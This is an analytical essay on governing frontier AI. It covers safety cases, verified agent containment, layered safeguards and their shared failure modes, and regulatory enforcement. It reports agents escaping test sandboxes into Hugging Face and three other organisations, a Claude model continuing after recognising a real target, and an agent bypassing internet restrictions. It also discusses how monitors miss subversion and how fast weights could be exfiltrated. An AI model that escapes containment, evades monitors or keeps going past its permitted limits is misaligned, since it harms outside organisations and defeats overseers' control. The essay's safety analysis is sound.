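Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that developers write a case of this kind before a major decision such as release. An independent reviewer would examine it and pass it to the decision-maker, such as a company's board or a regulator. The system would be presumed unsafe unless the developer showed otherwise.

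The safety frameworks that state laws now require set out a company's general policy, whereas in a safety case the developer has to explain why following that policy makes a particular system safe enough. The developer in the earlier example, which asked each model 500 questions about biological weapons, would have had to explain why 500 refusals were enough evidence, and a reviewer might have noticed that they were not.

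Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries. Experts identify the abilities it would need, and tests and outside red-teaming are used to check for them. The case includes a margin for a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

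They offer this only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sound. No feasible number of tests could directly support a figure of one in ten million per year, so it would depend mostly on the experts' judgement about which abilities are necessary. Developers are also losing the option of arguing that their models are incapable of causing harm. OpenAI could hardly argue that its models were incapable of hacking after they broke into Hugging Face. The developer of such a model has to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities for harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to assure this reliably for much more dangerous systems.

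### Safety as an afterthought

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. The paper draws on safety engineering, where British nuclear regulators formally introduced the safety case in 1965. Engineers in that field start the case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system.

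Much of the work on frontier AI concerns the decision to release a finished model. According to Feakins and colleagues, this work justifies release largely by showing that testers could find nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. An AI developer's safety case should likewise cover development choices, such as what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

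They also find gaps in published examples. One uses test results as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. A model might fail every hacking exercise and still succeed with a technique that the exercises did not include. The missing argument would need to establish that a model that fails the known exercises also cannot invent new attacks.

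This criticism is largely right, and it weakens the claim that safety cases will work for AI because they have worked in aviation. But AI developers would struggle to apply the remedy in full. A developer that removes information about dangerous biology from its training data can record the decision and test the result, but unlike an aircraft engineer, it cannot calculate how much safer the product has become. A safety case that covers the whole development process would give better reasons for confidence, but probably not a more reliable numerical estimate of safety.

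Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone already wanted to believe. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft is a precedent. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

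One possible remedy is to pay a rival team to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that they were originally meant to replace safety cases, not supplement them. That justifies caution, but it is a poor reason not to try using both. A company that expects to earn billions from a model has a strong incentive to write a persuasive safety case, and nobody inside it has a comparable incentive to argue that the model is dangerous.

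### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI applied the idea to training on 28 September 2026, the day it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation amount to a safety case, but doubts that it can yet produce safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

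This usefully extends the idea, since the Hugging Face break-in happened before release and a safety case written at release would have come too late. The guidelines call for stress tests, written dissents that imagine how the run could go wrong, and approval by senior staff, including the head of safety. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the list a good one but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A safety case would also need an argument that these steps are enough.

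OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. It names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the bodies that review or oversee these decisions.

It has also brought in outsiders to challenge some of its claims. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will spend four months checking whether

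- training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests and red-teaming fail to provoke subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims support one another less than they seem to. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion, the absence of recorded attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that the model made none. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

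Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

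### Could a regulator reject a weak case?

Regulators in other industries already have this power. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases, and an installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its case. Legislators could write the same rule for frontier models, but the American state laws don't require this approval.

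With that power, a regulator could reject many weak cases without knowing how dangerous the model was. It could refuse a case that multiplied two failure rates without evidence that the failures were independent, or that reported three million trials based on 3,000 scenarios. It could also refuse one whose tests left out a common use of the product, or whose developer had not disclosed the versions that failed. Because the developer has the burden of proof, the regulator would only need to point out the gap.

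Safety cases without an obvious gap would be harder to judge. Two competent reviewers could read the same argument about a one-in-ten-million risk and disagree about whether to believe it, and a developer could challenge a rejection as arbitrary. The law would need a rule for such disputes. If the regulator must approve any case in which it cannot find a specific fault, developers will benefit from every weakness in its expertise. A rule that let the regulator refuse whenever doubt remained could allow it to refuse every frontier model.

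Governments could test their reviewers before relying on them. They could commission 40 realistic safety cases, have experts hide a serious flaw in half of them, and ask several review teams to decide which to accept. If the teams accepted most of the flawed cases, approval would give the public little protection. If they rejected most of the sound ones, developers could fairly complain. The experiment would not show whether reviewers could catch the kinds of flaws the experts had not thought of, but it would be cheap compared with training a frontier model.

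## Can restrictions outside the model supply the guarantee?

A safety case is easier to review if it doesn't depend on what the model is inclined to do. Developers can aim for this by treating the model as untrustworthy and limiting what it can reach. If an agent has no way to send money, for example, the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether it would steal. This approach can give strong guarantees against specific actions, such as connecting to a machine that isn't on an approved list, but it can't stop a model from lying or giving dangerous advice. It also fails if the restrictions have gaps, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered gaps in theirs.

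### Restricting an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. Permissions can limit the agent to paying suppliers on a list, up to $5,000 a day. Isolation can keep it on a machine that connects only to the payment system. A runtime monitor can block suspicious payments, such as ten to the same supplier in an hour. The company can also require a manager to approve any payment above $1,000. Finally, it can keep a way to shut the agent down, which some legislators want to make compulsory.

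The daily limit provides a guarantee that no test of the model could. Even if the agent is malicious, or a criminal has taken control of it, the company loses at most $5,000 a day, provided that the payment software enforces the limit. The developer therefore has to prove that a small piece of ordinary software works, which is much more manageable than proving that a network with a trillion weights is safe. In 2009, for example, researchers completed a proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, met its specification.

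Monitors and human approval give weaker assurance, because they work only if someone or something recognises a bad action. If the agent asks for 500 approvals a day and each needs 30 seconds of thought, the manager will spend more than four hours a day on them. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, warn that tired reviewers will start approving requests automatically. They also advise against relying on a second AI agent to review them, since similar agents may make the same mistakes.

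### Proving the software between a model and its tools

An agent's model only produces requests, such as one to read a file, and ordinary software called an agent framework carries them out. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, propose verifying the framework while assuming nothing about the model. They compare this approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity if active control fails.

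They tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface that allows four kinds of action. The framework had to enforce three rules:

- the agent may read files only in an assigned folder
- it may use only tools on an approved list
- it must stop after a set number of steps.

The proof assumes the model could make any request at any time. At the start, the agent has done nothing, so it has broken no rule. The proof shows that whatever the agent requests next, the framework either carries out a permitted action or does nothing. The rules therefore still hold after one step and, by the same reasoning, after any number of steps. A more capable model gains no advantage, because the proof already covers every request it could make. The general limits on checking programs don't rule out this proof, because it is about one particular program.

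AI models wrote most of the specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a conventional verification program, checked them. Each part took Dafny between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds.

The guarantee holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified framework. If the agent can reach the internet by another route, the proof does not cover what it does there. The proof also does not cover the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and they recommend isolating the agent in addition to using the verified framework.

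A regulator would also need to examine the proved rules themselves, not just a certificate that they hold, because the rules may not restrict what they are supposed to. In one trial, an AI model wrote the specification for an agent that reads documents. Its rule required every entry in a list to be approved, but the specification never added the documents to that list. Since the list was always empty, the rule always held. The specification passed all the automated quality checks and Dafny verified it, although it placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

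Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the method cannot cover deception, manipulation or untruth. A framework can check who will receive an email and how many emails the agent has sent. Checking whether the email is honest would require interpreting the message and comparing it with the facts. Manipulation can also weaken other safeguards. For example, an agent that cannot exceed its payment limit may still persuade the manager to raise it.

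Broad permissions weaken the guarantee too. If one of the approved tools can run any command on the computer, proving that the agent uses only approved tools means little. Commercial agents often have dozens of tools, and researchers have not yet shown that the method works well with that many.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a driverless car, assuming that the AI system is malicious and infinitely intelligent. A separate controller acts as a shield, like the delivery robot's, and applies written rules to each driving command. Digital signatures protect the rules from tampering, because even a superintelligence could not feasibly guess the secret keys.

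The argument assumes that the AI system and the car's controls are on separate devices, that the AI system does not physically attack the hardware, and that people can write adequate rules. The last assumption is the hardest to justify. A signature can show that nobody has altered a rule against hitting pedestrians, but the controller must still use its sensors to detect whether a pedestrian is in the road.

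### The case for verified infrastructure

Gekker and colleagues want engineers to verify the frameworks, networks and computers on which agents run. They argue that agents will become too numerous and fast for people to observe much of what they do. A proof can rule out a whole class of weaknesses, whereas an ordinary repair usually removes only one. Proofs have required a lot of expert labour, but AI systems that write code may greatly reduce the amount needed.

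The agenda draws on more than 20 experts, who ranked permission frameworks third in importance and formal verification ninth but included neither among the ten priorities they considered most cost-effective. Some of the authors could profit from their recommendations. One co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, and the lead author works for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses these interests, and independent reviewers considered them when examining it.

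One proposal is to build computer networks that provably cannot let an agent send out more than a set amount of data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, an agent would need about 1,000 days to copy the weights to another company's computers. That could work well in a research laboratory. But a chatbot that sends 100 million answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, sends 200 gigabytes a day. A limit high enough to permit this would also let an agent send out all the weights in five days.

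### When two safeguards fail together

A proof covers only part of a system, so developers usually add several layers of protection. Suppose an agent's isolation fails to stop one forbidden action in 1,000, and a monitor misses one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both safeguards will fail on only one forbidden action in a million.

Now suppose each safeguard fails once in 1,000 forbidden actions, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, such as a fault in a server both depend on. The shared cause disables both safeguards once in 10,000 forbidden actions. Their other failures coincide less than once in a million, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all the joint failures. The safeguards fail together about 100 times as often as the developer would calculate by multiplying their failure rates.

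A third safeguard that failed once in 1,000 cases would reduce the joint rate to one in a billion if all the failures were independent. If it depended on the same server as the other two, adding it would make almost no difference. Even if only one in 1,000 of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, two safeguards would fail together about twice in a million cases, double the rate calculated by assuming independence.

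Testing may not reveal such rare causes, so engineers can look for them by listing everything each safeguard relies on, including suppliers, login systems and the staff who respond to alerts. An agent may also create a shared cause of failure by gaining control of a machine that runs several safeguards.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network. At Hugging Face they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

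OpenAI had assumed the isolation would hold, so it ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products and without the monitors it uses in much of its other research to read a model's reasoning. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying what the agents had done.

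Better monitors would also help only if people acted on the alerts. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation so that one compromised component should not be enough to give an agent internet access. It now monitors the reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that takes one action a second could take 1,800 actions in that time. OpenAI's eventual aim is for severe problems to trigger an automatic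 shutdown.

The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. During the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

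Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, the environment had internet access when both companies believed it had none. The models had also been told there was no access, and at first they took the real systems for part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense". It now requires testers to check that the test environment is isolated before every cybersecurity test, state exactly what the model may do, and monitor the test as it runs. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also added a test with a deliberately misconfigured environment and no permitted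 solution, to see whether a model will exceed its limits.

The earliest break-in happened in April. The Office of Rep. Casar complains in a letter that it went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic has not indicated that its own systems would ever have caught it. The criticism is fair, because two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either and the review began only after OpenAI's announcement.

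### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The questions seem to have done no harm. But Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

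The restrictions had a gap, and the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, and decided not to resume training the model involved. The pause on training had ended by mid-November.

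OpenAI says the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. The agent did it anyway, which is a good reason to have restrictions that don't depend on training.

In all three incidents, the developers were wrong about how their models could reach the outside world. Moon and Varshney's proof assumes this information is correct, so a verified framework would not by itself have prevented the break-ins. The incidents show that even a company with strong reasons to get this assumption right can get it wrong. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that a separate team has looked for routes out that the developers missed. Secure isolation may still be possible, because nobody had proved that these environments were sealed.

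### What developers can guarantee now, and what it costs

Restrictions are expensive for developers. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI says its stricter security has also caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July breach alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Earlier in the year, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

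These restrictions make the agent less useful. The table lists some guarantees that developers could offer today for a simple agent, provided that the software enforces the limit and the agent has no other route to the outside world.

| What the agent may do | What the developer can guarantee | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read one folder | It reads no other files | It can't find a document filed elsewhere |
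| Draft emails but not send them | No email goes out unless a person sends it | Someone must read and send every message |
| Connect to ten listed machines | It contacts no other machine | It can't search the web |
| Pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 a day | Losses stay within $5,000 a day | A new supplier or a large bill has to wait |
| Run any command with open internet access | Very little | Very little |

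The restrictions barely hinder an agent doing routine work such as paying invoices, because it rarely needs to do anything unexpected. They are a much bigger obstacle for an agent that does research or fixes unfamiliar software, since its value comes partly from finding tools and information that nobody listed in advance. Companies will be tempted to widen such an agent's permissions, and each added permission may weaken the guarantee.

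These guarantees also apply only where the developer or its customer controls the computer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can run it without the restrictions.

A chatbot that only answers questions already has almost no permissions. It can still explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the person reading the answer can follow the instructions. Limiting what the model can access does little to prevent this, so developers have to rely on training, filters and control over who may use it.

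## Can authorities detect and punish violations?

A sealed test environment or a payment limit protects other people only while the developer keeps it in place. A law that requires such restrictions therefore needs an authority that can learn that a system exists, get access to it, recognise a violation, identify who is responsible, and impose a consequence large enough to change what developers do. The European Union has the strongest powers to do this, but by early December 2026 its only publicly known actions against frontier developers were requests for information. American states can impose fines, but they are too small to matter much to a large developer.

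### Finding the systems and getting access

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. New York will make large developers register, and Illinois will require disclosure statements and may publish a list of compliant developers, according to EIN Presswire. These rules depend on companies reporting themselves. This is a small problem for commercial products, which companies advertise, but a larger one for models they use only internally.

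The EU's rules for frontier models applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. The Commission could not investigate developers, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so the €15 million limit matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

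A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, the draft regulation would let the Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that run it. With that access, an evaluator could look inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested, instead of relying on the developer's account.

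The Commission may not have enough people to do this often. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit using these powers has 36 people, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for staff working on AI safety. The Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies, so it has roughly four people for each. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

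American states have less access. Their laws mainly entitle them to documents and incident reports, and Illinois's compulsory audits do not start until 2028.

### What the Commission has asked

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The requests covered security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their models' break-ins, but the office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

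On 6 November the office sent both companies more questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office needed to ask because the Commission still had no overall picture of the incidents. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report break-ins does not help when the developer has not noticed them.

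Virkkunen also said that investigations could follow. That suggests no formal one had begun, although some news reports were already calling the requests an investigation.

### Recognising a violation and tracing it

Some violations are easy to recognise. Since 2 December the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A victim may discover the image, and an inspector can test the app. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This ban is about as close as current law comes to a red line on what an AI system produces. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines for applying it when it took effect.

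A break-in by an agent may leave no such evidence. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only by reviewing its own records. An outside authority would need those records too, or an employee willing to talk. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

It is even harder to show that a developer accepted too much risk. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings, access to the file and a chance to reply. In effect, the Commission has to make the case against the developer. Supporters of requiring proof of safety before release want doubt about a model's safety to count against the developer instead.

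Investigators must also trace the violation to a particular system and company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent, which turned out to be running on a combination of OpenAI models. OpenAI had records of the test and admitted responsibility. If a criminal had run a copied model on rented computers, there might have been no developer with records to consult.

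Legislators could make violations easier to trace by requiring developers to log their agents' actions in detail and keep the logs for, say, a year. They would also need to decide who is responsible when one company makes the model, another builds the agent and a third gives it instructions, because even a complete record of what each company did would not establish which of them broke the law.

### How large are the fines?

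Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, which is probably low for OpenAI or Anthropic today. The table compares the largest penalties with that revenue.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time the developer needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU, duties on frontier models | 3% of turnover ($600 million) | 11 days |
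| EU, banned AI systems | 7% of turnover ($1.4 billion) | 26 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation (proposed) | $2 million a day | 53 minutes of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order (proposed) | $20 million a day | 9 hours of each day |

A fine deters a company if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose the developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model a month early. A $3 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above one in six. But the Commission may impose much less, and no frontier developer has yet paid such a fine.

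Losing access to a market could matter more. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, an order to withdraw its models would cost it up to $4 billion a year. But the Commission may hesitate to issue such an order, because it would bear some of the blame for taking the product away from European hospitals and businesses.

The US government has already shown that it can quickly impose a serious consequence on an AI developer under existing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, Roll Call reports. The department lifted the controls later that month. However, export controls are a poor substitute for a safety rule that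 tells developers in advance what they must do.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a more direct power. It would cover companies that offer others a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing at cloud prices, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

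The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system, cut off its users, or suspend a suspicious account. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
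- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

This is broader than California's definition of a reportable incident.

Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down the system. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also appeal to a federal court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, and the department would check compliance, if necessary by inspecting the site.

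The daily penalties are large compared with state fines, but the largest developers might still find it cheaper to disobey. If the $20 billion developer earned all its revenue from one system, shutting it down would cost $55 million a day in revenue, while defying the order would cost $20 million a day in penalties. The bill would therefore depend on the courts, rather than the fine, to make a very rich company comply. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and a company that ignored the court would risk being held in contempt.

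A more basic gap is that the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". But the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question whether the bill would cover such an incident.

A government lawyer could argue that the test exception stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on a structured test, and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. Congress could settle both points by extending the bill to unreleased models and to any action that affects computers outside the test.

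Congress would also have to act before 3 January, when the bill will lapse along with the other pending bills. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the deadline. He has since won election to the House Democratic leadership, so the bill has a good chance of returning in the new Congress.

### Models that stay inside the company

European law has a similar gap. Some lawyers say the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official reads it differently in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is sensible, but a court might not find it in the Act's text. It would also give the Commission no power until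 a model had escaped.

California and Illinois will receive regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These give the states some information, but the developer writes them, and no customer or outside researcher can compare them with the model's behaviour. The problem will grow if companies use unreleased models to build their successors. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

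A legislature could instead apply its rules when a developer first lets a model use tools or connect to a network. The developer would have to notify the regulator at that point, even if it didn't plan to sell the model. This would have covered the summer's break-ins, but it would also make regulators responsible for many harmless experiments.

### Weights that anyone can download

A shutdown order cannot disable copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act largely sidesteps this problem by covering companies that offer a system through an online service or similar means, and exempting systems offered only for personal, academic or other non-commercial use. A cloud company that earned enough from running someone else's open-weight model could be covered, while the developer that gave the model away might not be. The bill requires the department to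 consider how companies release weights when it updates these definitions each year.

An EU order to withdraw an open-weight model would also leave existing copies in use, and someone could remove the safeguards from one with a little extra training. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes far less.

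Authorities can still prosecute people who misuse open-weight models after release and pressure websites that distribute them, as they do with pirated films. That would reduce casual misuse but not stop a determined attacker. Enforcement for these models therefore has to happen mostly before release.

### Developers in other countries

The Commission sent questions to Chinese as well as American companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It can do this because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact.

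EU enforcement works only if the company values the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company that earns 2% of its turnover in the EU could be fined more than it earns there in a year, and might prefer to leave. Its model could still harm Europeans, because an agent running in another country can break into a computer in Paris. The Kill Switch Act would let American officials investigate abroad, but only "consistent with applicable law", so they would usually need the other government's permission. Without an international agreement on inspections, authorities have little power over a developer that neither sells in their market nor keeps assets there.

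### Auditors whom developers pay

Legislators who lack expert inspectors can require audits, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose that client, and perhaps others who hear about it. Illinois's law includes standards meant to keep auditors free of financial conflicts of interest. California's AB 1405 sets up a register that will help customers and regulators identify qualified auditors. The register would also deter careless work if the state removed careless auditors from it, but the developer would still be the client.

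The EU has stricter rules for its own experts. Members of its scientific panel may not work for a developer or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

A study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Factories there normally hired their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and have other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

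Legislators could copy this arrangement for AI by charging developers a fee and letting the regulator assign the auditors. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the smoke from the same chimney again, because two competent teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. They should still agree on whether the developer ran the tests it promised and reported the incidents recorded in its logs.

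### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, and its policy since then has been to continue if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Competition makes a promise to pause hard to keep. Suppose two developers would each lose $1 billion if both paused for three months, but one that paused alone would lose $5 billion because customers would leave for its rival. Both might accept the smaller loss for safety, but neither would accept the larger one, so each will keep going unless it trusts the other to stop. Anthropic also had a safety reason not to pause alone, since a careful company that stops may leave the field to less careful ones. But every company can use this reasoning to justify continuing, including those that wrongly consider themselves careful.

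An authority could change this calculation by making both developers pause, but current American law would not. Even in California, a large developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The state can therefore punish a company for secretly breaking a promise, but not for openly withdrawing it. To prevent such withdrawals, legislators would have to write the condition for pausing into the law or require a regulator's consent before a developer weakens its framework.

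### Evidence that enforcement works

Regulators could estimate how many incidents they miss. Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, and inspectors who search the logs independently find 20, of which the developers had reported 10. The developers then seem to report about half of all incidents, so the true total is probably near 60. The estimate would be too low if developers and inspectors tended to miss the same well-hidden incidents. Regulators could check for this by having a few trusted employees stage harmless escapes from test environments and counting how many the company detected and reported on time.

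Authorities would also need to show that penalties change conduct. A good test would be a case in which the Commission ordered a developer to do something expensive, such as delaying a release, and the developer complied after losing in court. Inspectors could then check whether other developers had corrected the same fault before anyone ordered them to. If they had not, the penalty was probably too small or the chance of detection too low.
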